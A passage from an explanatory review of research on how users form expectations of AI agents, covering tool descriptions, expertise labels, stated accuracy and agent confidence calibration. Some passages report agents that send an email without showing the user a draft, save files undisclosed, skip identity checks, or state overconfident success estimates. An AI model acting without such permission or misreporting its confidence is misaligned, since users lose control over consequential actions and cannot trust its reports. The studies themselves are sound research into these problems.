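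Some of these mistakes are understandable because similar-looking products have different tools. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. A user who had seen this in ChatGPT could reasonably have expected it in another chat window with the same model. The chatbot often failed to correct such expectations and explicitly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations. The researchers conclude that systems need to communicate their capabilities outside the conversation.

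A visible list of functions is one way to tell users what an agent can do. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version with 270 American Reddit users in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* Participants read a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines alongside a panel labelled "AI Assistant". For some, the panel offered only a summary. For others, it also offered topic tags and a fact-check, and a label gave the number of functions. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance, so the assistant did nothing during the study.

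Of those who saw three functions, 96% correctly answered that the assistant had more than one, and they rated it as clearly more multifunctional than the other group did. But the extra functions had no statistically reliable effect on how intelligent people thought it was, or on any of the study's three measures of trust: ability, integrity (whether it seemed honest and principled) and benevolence (whether it seemed to have the user's interests in mind).

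A small effect on trust is still possible, because the estimates for intelligence and ability were slightly positive and the researchers chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects. All three functions were harmless forms of advice, so a list that included "send email" or "make payments" might affect trust differently. The study also did not ask participants to predict what the assistant would do, so it cannot show whether the longer list made their expectations more accurate.

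Mao and colleagues also tested a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. The explanation didn't reliably change any of the ratings, including perceived intelligence.

The Reddit users in that study had only a few items to read. Lists of permissions are often longer, and people often ignore them. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screens that Android phones then displayed before installing an app, where users could either accept all of the app's permissions or cancel the installation. In both an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25 others, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

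These results are old, and phone permissions differ from tool descriptions. Android enforced permissions, so an app without permission to read contacts normally couldn't read them, whereas a read-only hint doesn't stop a tool from making changes. But users facing an agent's consent screen also have to read a list of technical powers while trying to do something else. Even the few people who understood the Android screen learned only what an app could do, not when it would do it.

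### The gap between "can" and "will"

An accurate description of a tool can still lead users to make poor predictions about an agent. Suppose a refund tool works on 95% of calls, and an agent calls it for 80 of 100 refund requests. On average, 76 requests succeed, but a user who took the tool's success rate for the agent's would expect 95.

Another 50 users only ask about the returns policy, but the agent files claims for five of them. The tool might work perfectly all five times. Users could not have predicted the 20 missing calls or the five unwanted ones from the tool's description, because the model chooses when to call the tool.

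Tools can also fail to work together as a user expects. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, describe asking ChatGPT to plot data from a public dataset about leaves. ChatGPT could browse the web, but it plotted simulated data because the separate tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user who knew only that ChatGPT could browse and draw charts, and not when each ability was available, would probably have predicted the wrong result.

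Pochampally and colleagues' study of delegation regret shows that users can know what an agent is able to do without knowing whether it will ask first. Students had asked OpenClaw to write and send an email to a professor, so they knew it could, but they didn't know it would send the email without showing them the draft. Even a perfectly accurate description of the email tool wouldn't have helped, because the agent and the application determine whether the user sees a draft first.

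The researchers inferred students' regret from written comments that criticised the agent for acting without permission and from ratings of how well it had done the task, rather than asking students to rate their regret. Two researchers developed the categories for the comments. In their comments on the email task, 18 of the 20 students wanted a preview. One wrote that sending the email unchecked seemed risky, but also that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

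"Regret" may be too strong a word for some of these reactions. A student who wants to see a draft first doesn't necessarily wish the email had never been sent. The evidence is stronger that students wanted control over sending the email than that they would have stopped it.

When the students asked for a two-day schedule, OpenClaw also saved it as a file. This was much less risky than the email, but eight of the 20 still expressed surprise, even though the schedule was one of the tasks for which they felt little need to approve the agent's actions first. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the discomfort to the lack of disclosure, not to the file itself. A short note that the agent may save files could be enough here, whereas users needed a chance to stop the email.

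Even before the tasks, 15 of the 20 students named security and unintended actions as a concern. But a general worry about unexpected actions does not help a user predict which action an agent will take or when. After the tasks, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews of the agent's actions.

### What would a more useful description include?

Bansal and colleagues list questions users may need answered before relying on an agent, such as what information it can access, whether it can make permanent changes, and whether they can interrupt it without side effects. They also discuss changes the user didn't request, such as signing someone up for a credit card to get a cheaper flight. Their paper draws on earlier research and their experience building agents. It does not test whether answering these questions helps users predict what an agent will do.

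The table applies these questions to the refund tool and adds one about failures. The additions in the last column are invented.

| Question | What the current format offers | What the description could add |
|---|---|---|
| What can it access? | A hint about outside entities, but none about private data | "Reads your order history and saved payment method." |
| Can the user undo its effects? | A hint that separates destructive changes from additions | "You cannot withdraw a claim after the shop approves it." |
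| Can the user interrupt it safely? | No dedicated field | "Stopping partway may lock the order for 24 hours." |
| What else could change? | No dedicated field | "Filing a claim ends the warranty." |
| When does it fail? | No dedicated field | "The shop usually rejects claims for sale items." |

Developers could already put all of this in the free-text description, but the model also uses that text to choose a tool, and extra detail makes it longer. The format has no separate field for explaining a tool's consequences to users in plain language. Adding one would also make it easier for an application to show the relevant sentence in an approval dialog.

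The last row may be the most useful for discrimination. In the earlier example, Ben knew that the agent succeeded on 60% of refund claims, but not which ones. Suppose half the claims are for full-price items, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and half are for sale items, where it succeeds 30% of the time. The overall rate is still 60%. If Ben knew this breakdown, his Brier score for refund claims would improve from 0.24 to 0.15.

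It could also change what he delegates. If he hands over 100 claims, half of them for full-price items, about 60 succeed and 40 fail. If he hands over only the full-price claims, about 45 succeed and five fail, and he can deal with the rest himself.

An experiment with AI advisers suggests that people can use this kind of information. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told participants how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Each of the 225 participants did one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. The descriptions could make people's final decisions more accurate, both by helping them notice the AI's mistakes and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate.

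However, those participants were deciding whether to accept an answer about a case they could examine. Someone delegating a refund claim has to recognise in advance that it belongs to a group the agent handles badly. That is easy if the group is "sale items", but much harder if the agent fails when "the shop's page loads slowly" or "the request is ambiguous", because the user may not know that either condition applies.

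It is also unclear who could write such descriptions. The tool's developer may know the shop's rules, but not how often a particular model chooses the wrong order. The model's developer can measure that for common tools, but not for every server a user might install. The application's developer controls when the agent asks for confirmation. Bansal and colleagues suggest an "agent card" that brings such information together, but doubt that one could list every capability in enough detail. They note that the equivalent document for GPT-4 is more than 60 pages long, which few casual users would read.

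Any failure rates would also need updating. If the company replaces the model, an agent may get better at one kind of claim and worse at another while the tool's code stays the same. If the shop changes its rules, a description that was accurate last month may now be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not track how descriptions become outdated as code changes. An old figure such as "succeeds on 90% of claims" could be worse than no figure, since it gives users a precise expectation that is no longer correct.

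## What happens when an AI is presented as expert or highly capable?

Citing a figure such as "succeeds on 90% of claims" is one of four common ways to declare an AI system competent. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Form | Example for a refund agent | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Expert refund agent" | A rank, with no test behind it |
| Persona or professional style | Messages written in the manner of a consumer lawyer | Tone, vocabulary and structure |
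| Stated accuracy | "Recovers the money in 90% of claims" | A number that someone could check |
| Role description | "Your personal assistant" or "a tool for filing forms" | A comparison with something familiar |

All four often reach users before the agent has done anything, when users have little else to judge it by. The experiments below used systems that sorted text, chatted, played a game or gave advice. None let a system act on a user's accounts, so they are indirect evidence about delegation.

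### How a claim changes expectations

A claim of expertise can raise a user's initial expectations. Suppose a user would start with a Beta(5, 5) belief about an agent's success rate, which has a mean of 50%, but starts with Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 80%, after reading "expert refund agent". The agent then succeeds on five claims out of ten. Under Bayes' rule, the user now expects a success rate of 65% with the label and 50% without it. The gap has halved, and after 100 claims with 50 successes it would be under three points. A label can therefore still affect expectations after several tasks, even for a user who updates correctly, so a lasting difference isn't proof of bias.

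A claim of expertise can also affect how the user judges what the agent does. Suppose four of the ten claims succeed, four fail and two bring store credit when the user wanted cash. A user who expects expert work might count the store credit as a success, which gives an estimate of 0.70. Another might feel let down and count it as a failure, which gives 0.60. Psychologists call this assimilation when people judge an experience in line with their expectations, and contrast when they judge it by how far it differs from them.

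The contrast between an AI's declared expertise and its actual performance may affect users' satisfaction more than their predictions of how well it will perform. A user who is annoyed that an "expert" recovers only 60% of refunds may still predict that rate correctly. Many of the studies below measured ratings of the system, which mix satisfaction with prediction.

### Does a stated accuracy figure correct expectations?

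Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments in which people made predictions with a model's help. They measured trust by asking about it and by counting how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. They found that both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and that the effect of the stated figure could depend on what people observed. A user who delegates refund claims to an agent and never checks them sees little of its actual accuracy, so a stated figure might influence their trust for longer.

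Telling users an AI's true accuracy can lower inflated expectations without fully correcting them. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. Early tests showed that people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to fall short of their expectations. In the first study, participants tried the assistant on four emails, and some then saw a gauge showing the 50% figure. Those who saw the gauge expected 68% accuracy on average, compared with 79% among those who didn't, so the gauge removed only about 40% of the excess over the true figure.

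The second study showed that an overall accuracy figure can give people little idea of what using a system will be like. Participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant, both right on ten. One version made eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other made two false alarms and missed eight. Participants who used the version with more false alarms judged it 71% accurate, while those who used the other judged it 58% accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that false alarms take less effort to deal with, since users can ignore a wrong highlight but must enter a missed meeting by hand.

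Preparing users with the gauge, examples or a control slider made them more satisfied with the version that missed more requests and more willing to accept it. Acceptance included wanting to use the assistant and recommending it to others. Users may have become more accepting of an assistant that is wrong half the time because they learned to work around its errors, or only because they minded them less.

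Other experiments with accuracy figures have had conflicting results about the direction of the effect. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deceptive texts with a machine's help. They trusted the machine more when they saw any accuracy figure than when they saw none, even if the figure was only 50%, which is no better than a coin toss when the two possible answers are equally common. Perhaps people took the figure as a sign that someone had tested the machine. When the researchers also explained the 50% figure as a frequency, trust fell almost to the level with no figure.

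*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. The effect of stating an accuracy figure probably depends on what accuracy people already expected. Users of the meeting assistant initially expected well above 50%, so the true figure was lower than they had assumed.

### When performance contradicts the claim

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested role descriptions that suggested either low competence, such as a toddler, or high competence, such as a shrewd executive. In the main study, 260 participants planned a trip with what they took to be an AI agent. A hidden person wrote its replies without knowing which description the participant had seen.

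Participants rated the agent as more usable, and were keener to adopt and cooperate with it, when its description suggested low competence. This fits a contrast effect, since even a human operator fell short of what the high-competence descriptions led people to expect. However, people who expected a warm agent judged it more favourably, which fits an assimilation effect. In a separate study, people were more interested in trying systems whose descriptions suggested competence, so the same claim can attract users and then disappoint them.

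Participants in that experiment did not use a language model, but the 162 American participants in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) did. The study used three GPT models and three Claude models, ranked as bottom, middle or top within each family. A landing page introduced the model by name and release year, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model the participant was using (matched), a better one (oversold) or a worse one (undersold). Each condition had 54 participants.

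Before the tasks, participants rated how useful and easy to use they expected the model to be, and how intelligent it seemed.

| Condition | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations in their ratings of usefulness, a small-to-medium effect, and by 0.66 in their ratings of intelligence, a medium effect. The intelligence gap was larger between the matched and undersold groups than between the oversold and matched groups, but the design rules out taking this as evidence that underselling matters more than overselling. Participants had not yet used the model, so only the page they saw could affect their ratings. Two-thirds of the oversold group saw a top model's page and the rest saw a middle one. The matched group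 saw all three pages equally often, and two-thirds of the undersold group saw a bottom model's page. The same share of top pages is replaced by bottom ones from oversold to matched as from matched to undersold, so any difference between the two gaps is chance.

The paper's description of the procedure puts these questionnaires before the landing page, but its analysis treats the answers as effects of the page, which they could not be if the questionnaires came first. A gap as large as the one for intelligence would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the description of the procedure is probably mistaken.

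Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, ratings rose in the undersold group, fell in the oversold group and fell slightly in the matched group. With the model's real rank held constant, ratings fell further the more the page had exaggerated, so people did notice when performance contradicted the claim.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap between the groups' ratings narrowed but did not close. The evidence for this is weaker than for their finding that people revised their ratings, because the paper reports the changes but not the average ratings after use or a test of the remaining gap. Even if a gap remained, three tasks are few enough that a user who followed Bayes' rule could still have a higher opinion of an oversold model.

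The page had no detectable effect on the quality of what people produced. Using a real model one rank higher was associated with an improvement of 0.44 on a standardised scale, while moving from undersold to matched, or from matched to oversold, was associated with an improvement of 0.14, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters (a correlation of about 0.30), though the raters agreed with each other no better. The study could have missed a small effect of the page.

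On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and their final acronyms were closer to the model's own wording (0.32 against 0.17 for the undersold group, where 1 means identical). This suggests that they adopted more of the model's output. But by design they also used weaker models on average, and these group comparisons don't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the model.

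Changes in participants' ratings of the model were almost unrelated to the quality of their work. They were related to whether the model had met expectations and whether participants had become more confident working with it. Unsurprisingly, people who felt let down lowered their ratings. Noise in the quality scores would also hide part of any link with performance. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a satisfied user's rating as a measure of how well the system did.

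These participants saw every draft and could ask for another, so a mistaken expectation harmed them less than it might harm someone who delegates a refund claim.

### Professional style and the label above it

Advice can seem expert because of how it is written, even without a label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested style and label separately. For each of eight money problems, they wrote three versions of the advice: one neutral and analytical, like an AI assistant's; one structured and based on principles, like a financial planner's; and one informal and based on experience, like a forum post. All three had the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning.

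Each of 285 American adults read advice on four of the problems and rated it on ten seven-point questions. One group saw correct source labels, another saw none, and a third saw false ones, so AI-style advice might appear under a planner's name.

Across the whole sample, people rated expert-style advice more favorably than AI-style advice on nine of the ten questions, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. They were more willing to trust it (0.24) and rely on it (0.23), and thought it less likely to cause financial harm (0.27). Without any labels, they still rated it more favorably on eight questions. Both styles gave the same recommendation, so the quality of the recommendation doesn't explain why people were more willing to rely on the expert-style advice.

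Some of the preference may be reasonable, because participants also found the expert version easier to read and its reasoning clearer, and advice is easier to use when the reader understands it. The researchers varied tone, structure and framing together, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered.

False labels had a narrower effect. The reported gains for AI-style advice were in fit with the person's situation and overall quality, not in willingness to trust or rely on it. AI-style advice under a planner or forum label scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on both questions than unlabelled AI-style advice. But a correct AI label raised the rating for fit by almost as much (0.40), so part of that gain may come from having any label. The expert label produced the clearest increases, at 0.47 on both questions, though this was a descriptive comparison and not a main test.

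The study by Kapadia and colleagues shows that style and labels can change trust even when the recommendation stays the same. They argue that false labels can distort how people calibrate trust. That is plausible, but the study can't show whether anyone's trust became more or less accurate. Participants never learned whether any advice worked, and they stated intentions about other people's money problems.

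An agent's style is easy to change. A developer could instruct the model to write like a consumer lawyer without changing its tools or its knowledge of the shop's rules. Its closing message would sound more professional whether or not the refund had gone through.

### Companions, tools and superhuman players

The way a system's role is described can change what people believe about it without changing how much they rely on it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first study, with 470 participants, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point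 scale).

Participants did not trust the models' outputs more after the companion video, where trust averaged 4.31 out of 7, than after the tool video, where it averaged 4.77. A system can apparently seem more like a mind but less reliable as a tool, so describing it in a friendly role doesn't necessarily lead people to see it as competent.

In the second study, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with no significant difference among the four groups (74% to 77%).

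The machine video did make people more wary of responses that contradicted themselves. Participants who had seen it agreed with 57% of those responses, compared with 62% for the sample as a whole. This may be useful vigilance, but half of the contradictory responses gave the correct answer, so agreeing with fewer of them doesn't mean participants could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that using Theta's responses weakened some effects of the videos. People who had seen the companion or tool video attributed less cognitive ability to language models if they had already worked through the questions. Together with the stable rate of agreement, this suggests that seeing a specific answer can influence people more than a general description of the technology. Role descriptions might matter more when people delegate before seeing any answer, but neither study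 tested that.

Claims of "superhuman" ability are a more extreme case, but the evidence on them is poor. In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) studied the strategy game StarCraft II, mainly with players simulated by Google's Gemini model. Simulated novices' trust in an AI opponent rose from 2.45 to 4.50 out of 5 when its superhuman ability was disclosed, and simulated experts' trust rose from 1.70 to 4.35. These differences are more than three standard deviations, far larger than any in the experiments with people above. Chua, Wang and Yao also interpret the same statistic for experts as a rise in trust in one place and a fall in another.

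Chua and colleagues also recruited 32 human players. Novices and experts trusted the AI more when they knew it was superhuman, while intermediate players trusted it less. With so few people spread over three skill levels and three conditions, these averages could easily change in a larger sample. The measure of trust also included wanting another match, which is a poor measure of whether someone would let an agent handle a refund. The results are best treated as hypotheses to test, such as that the same claim may affect beginners and specialists differently.

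### When does a label carry information?

The more often incompetent systems carry a label, the less reasonable it is to infer competence from it. Suppose half of all refund agents succeed on 90% of claims and the other half on 50%. A user who knows only this should expect an agent picked at random to succeed on 70% of claims.

Suppose half of the available agents are good and succeed on 90% of claims, while the other half are poor and succeed on 50%. An independent tester gives a badge to 80% of the good agents and 20% of the poor ones. By Bayes' rule, an agent with the badge has an 80% chance of being good, so the user should expect it to succeed on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of claims. For an agent without the badge, the figure is 58%. A user who delegates only when the expected success rate is above 70% would therefore choose only agents with the badge. But if every developer calls its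 agent an "expert", the word doesn't help the user tell good agents from poor ones, and the expected success rate stays at 70%.

A persona can mislead a user in the same way. Suppose a developer adds "You are an expert in consumer refunds" to the model's hidden instructions, which changes the tone of its messages but leaves its success rate at 60%. A user who had correctly expected 60% now expects 80%, and their Brier score for refund claims worsens from 0.24 to 0.28. If they delegate whenever they expect success more than 70% of the time, they switch from delegating no claims to delegating all of them, and 40 in every 100 fail. The user is more confident but no better at telling which claims will succeed. If the instruction did improve the agent's work, the developer could measure the improvement and report that instead.

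A measured success rate is more informative, provided it comes from the same kind of task. In the landing-page experiment, a model's real rank predicted the quality of the messages and acronyms, so participants could have learned something useful about those tasks from an honest page. The page would have been no detectable help with the pictures, whose quality didn't differ reliably by rank because the same image generator drew all of them.

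A stated success rate has to measure the outcome the user cares about. "Succeeds on 90% of claims" might mean that the agent submitted the form, that the shop accepted the claim or that the money arrived. If the developer tested only full-price items, even an accurate figure could make someone with a sale item far too confident.

Even a relevant figure usually measures only how well the agent does the job, not whether it stays within what it is authorised to do, for example by asking before it accepts store credit. A developer could test that separately and report how often the agent asks before taking an irreversible step.

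### Can modest descriptions make people rely too little?

Describing an agent modestly to avoid overreliance may lead users to refuse help that would have served them well. The deception-detection experiment provides some evidence of this. When the machine's stated accuracy was lower than 87%, people trusted it less and generally made less accurate judgements themselves, so its advice was probably worth following.

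In the experiment with metaphors, describing the agent as less competent led to better ratings from people whom the researchers had asked to use it. But people choosing what to try preferred systems that sounded competent. Outside a laboratory, some people who would have been pleasantly surprised by an agent described as a "toddler" would never have opened it.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of refund claims, but its cautious introduction leads a user to expect 65%. If the user delegates only when they expect a success rate above 70%, they will file every claim themselves and never see the agent succeed. Underreliance caused by a modest description could therefore last longer than disappointment caused by an exaggerated one.

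Modest descriptions don't always have this drawback. In the landing-page experiment, participants who saw the system undersold produced work of similar quality to everyone else's, after accounting for the model they actually used. In the email study, telling people about the assistant's limits did not reduce acceptance overall. But participants in both studies had to use the system, so neither can show how many people a modest description would have put off.

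Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a description implying high competence may attract new users, but that they may then abandon the agent unless a more modest description quickly replaces it. Switching descriptions this way might work for a chatbot that helps plan a trip, because the user can correct their expectations before booking anything. It is less suitable for an agent that acts, because the first task a new user delegates could be a refund claim that they can't withdraw.

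## Can users rely on what an agent says about its own confidence?

A user could learn from an agent's stated confidence that a particular refund claim is likely to fail, which a badge or an overall accuracy figure can't show. For that to work, the agent has to express more confidence when it is going to succeed than when it isn't, and the user has to interpret its wording correctly. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately. The evidence about agents comes from systems that search the web, run code or handle simulated customer requests, while the evidence about people comes from experiments in which a system only answered questions.

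### Measuring stated confidence

The usual measure of how far stated confidence departs from results is *expected calibration error*. It sorts tasks into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) · |*s* − *c*|,

where *n* is the number of tasks in a group, *N* is the total, *s* is the group's success rate and *c* is its average stated confidence. This table uses invented numbers for an agent that handles 100 refund claims and succeeds on 60.

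| Stated confidence | Claims | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Gap × share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 33 | 66% | 24 points | 12 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points | 1 point |

The expected calibration error is 16 points, or 0.16. A developer could reduce it to zero by relabelling the three groups 66%, 60% and 45%. An agent that stated 60% for every claim would also have an error of zero, but its user would be in the same position as Ana, who knew the overall success rate but not which tasks were more likely to succeed.

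Discrimination needs its own measure, commonly AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The agent in the table scores 0.58, and relabelling the groups doesn't change that. If the agent instead stated the true success rates from the earlier example, 90% for full-price items and 30% for sale items, its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.81.

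### How tools change an agent's confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave a small language model factual questions and maths problems under three conditions: with no tool, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool it had been trained to use. The tool was a search engine for the factual questions and a Python interpreter for the maths. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong under all three conditions.

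| Question set | Tool | No tool | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, while faulty code often produces an error message. If so, an agent that only reads a shop's returns policy may be more prone to overconfidence than one that submits a form the shop's website can reject.

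Code had limited benefit, since the trained model was still almost 90% confident in its wrong maths answers. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model used search only for facts and code only for maths. The measure covers only wrong answers, so a model that became less confident about everything would appear to have improved.

Xuan and colleagues then tried to train better confidence into search agents. Ordinary training rewards a model for right answers, which gives it no reason to report doubt. Their reward also depends on the stated confidence *q*, from 0 to 1:

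- a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²);
- a wrong answer earns −β₂*q*².

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how strongly confidence affects the reward. Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer, which is always at least 1, and lowers the reward for a wrong answer, which is never more than 0.

Under a simpler reward from earlier work, a right answer with zero confidence scored no higher than a wrong answer with zero confidence. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if it reports low confidence in its answers. The smallest model trained with this reward had a low calibration error of 0.09 on Natural Questions, but it answered only 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% after ordinary training.

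With the new reward, the same model's calibration error on factual questions from outside its training set fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while its accuracy went from 35% to 37%. Its AUROC improved less, from 0.70 to 0.76. Training also helped with maths, but the calibration error on the two AIME competitions stayed above 0.5. The models had only three to seven billion parameters, and every question had a short, checkable answer. It is unknown whether the much larger models behind commercial agents would respond the same way, or whether the training would help with a task like handling a refund.

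### Better calibration without better warnings

Some evidence covers larger models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general tasks from the GAIA test, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which include issuing refunds. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

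Recent models, especially Anthropic's, had become noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they estimated more accurately how often they succeed. Discrimination, the ability to recognise which tasks they had failed, had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Such an agent's stated confidence is therefore realistic on average but gives users little warning that a particular task has failed.

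Errors in earlier tests may have made agents look more overconfident than they were. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, and an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, calibration improved more than any other measure. However, the remaining 26 tasks are few for judging discrimination. The agents also gave their ratings in response to a direct question, and they may express confidence differently in an ordinary closing message.

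The researchers also measured consistency, which affects how much users can learn from experience. They ran each task five times, calculated (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. For example, two agents might both succeed on 60% of refund claims. If one always succeeds on the same 60 claims in 100 and always fails on the rest, it scores 1, and a user could learn which kinds of claim to give it. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every claim, it scores about 0.04 over many runs, and its past results won't help a user choose which claims to give it. Consistency was low across all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

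Rabanser and colleagues suggest studying whether users would judge agents more accurately if they saw measured reliability instead of the agent's own confidence statements. They didn't test this. A measured figure wouldn't depend on the agent's self-assessment, but it would still be an average. Users also may not fully believe it, just as the meeting assistant's accuracy gauge only partly corrected people's expectations.

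A model's internal representations may contain better information about individual tasks. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used these representations to predict whether a model would complete tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. Their predictions were better than those from simpler methods based on the text the model generated. They used three small models whose internals they could inspect, but users of commercial models generally don't have that access.

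### Confidence in a task of many steps

Unlike a single answer, a refund claim may take several steps, such as finding the order, reading the policy, choosing a reason and filling in the form. Suppose it takes ten steps, each independently has a 98% chance of success, and any failed step ruins the claim. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. An agent could truthfully report 98% confidence before every step and still fail on nearly one claim in five. At 95% per step, it would succeed on only about 60% of claims.

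The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent that picks the wrong order at the start will probably get several later steps wrong too. The overall success rate would be 98% if the failures always fell on the same claims, and 80% if no two ever fell on the same claim, because the ten 2% risks would then add up. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes could do better than either figure. A user therefore can't tell from the confidence attached to each step how likely the whole task is to succeed.

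*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes instead that an agent's stated confidence at every step should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far. In the example with independent steps, the agent should state 82% at the start and about 90% once five steps have succeeded. The paper also argues that there is often no single correct next step, because an agent can reach the same result in several ways.

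Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe three difficulties in calibrating an agent's confidence that don't arise in the same way with single answers: errors that compound, uncertainty from external tools and failures that are hard to trace. They train a separate predictor on confidence signals from the agent's whole run. Its estimate could help a user decide whether to check a finished claim, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to delegate.

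A user deciding whether to delegate needs an estimate before the agent starts. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chances of success before, during and after tasks. The agents were overconfident throughout, and some that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the agents had less information. The difference wasn't always statistically significant. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. An advance estimate may therefore help a user rank tasks even when the number is far too high.

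Confidence in the result also doesn't cover side effects, such as closing the user's account with the shop. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues measured rule-breaking separately from success. For example, an airline agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check. In their customer-service tests, the most common violation was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong. Their confidence question covered only the agent's solution, so users couldn't learn from the answer how likely the agent was to have stayed within its authorisation boundary.

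### How people read confident wording

Most agents express confidence in words rather than calibrated percentages. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran early experiments on how people interpret such words. American participants saw hard trivia questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look up the answer themselves later.

In one experiment, 25 people saw only the opening of each AI answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and had to choose between relying on the AI and looking the answer up. Because they chose before seeing the answer, this is closer to delegation than most studies of chatbots. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time both when the opening was confident and when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When it was hesitant, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People apparently take the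 absence of doubt as a sign of confidence, so they may read a closing message such as "I've filed your claim" as certain even if the agent has no good evidence that the shop received it.

The researchers also tested nine models from 2023 and found that they mostly gave plain statements and rarely expressed doubt unless asked to. Of the answers the models worded confidently, 47% were wrong. Training on human ratings may partly explain why they rarely expressed doubt. An open-source model that scores answers for use in training gave plain statements an average of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hesitant ones −1.86.

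Other participants saw full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. For one group of 25, confident answers were always right and hesitant ones always wrong, a cleaner split than any real agent's wording provides. These participants started by relying on 94% of confident answers and 7% of hesitant ones, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% and 1%. They had little to learn because they already expected confident answers to be right and hesitant ones to be wrong.

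Another group of 25 saw five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds. In those rounds, they relied on 81% of confident answers, and 66% of confident answers were correct. The difference doesn't show that they relied too much, because of how the rounds were scored. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. Relying therefore gained points on average whenever an answer was more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who knew only that 66% of confident answers were correct should have relied on all of them.

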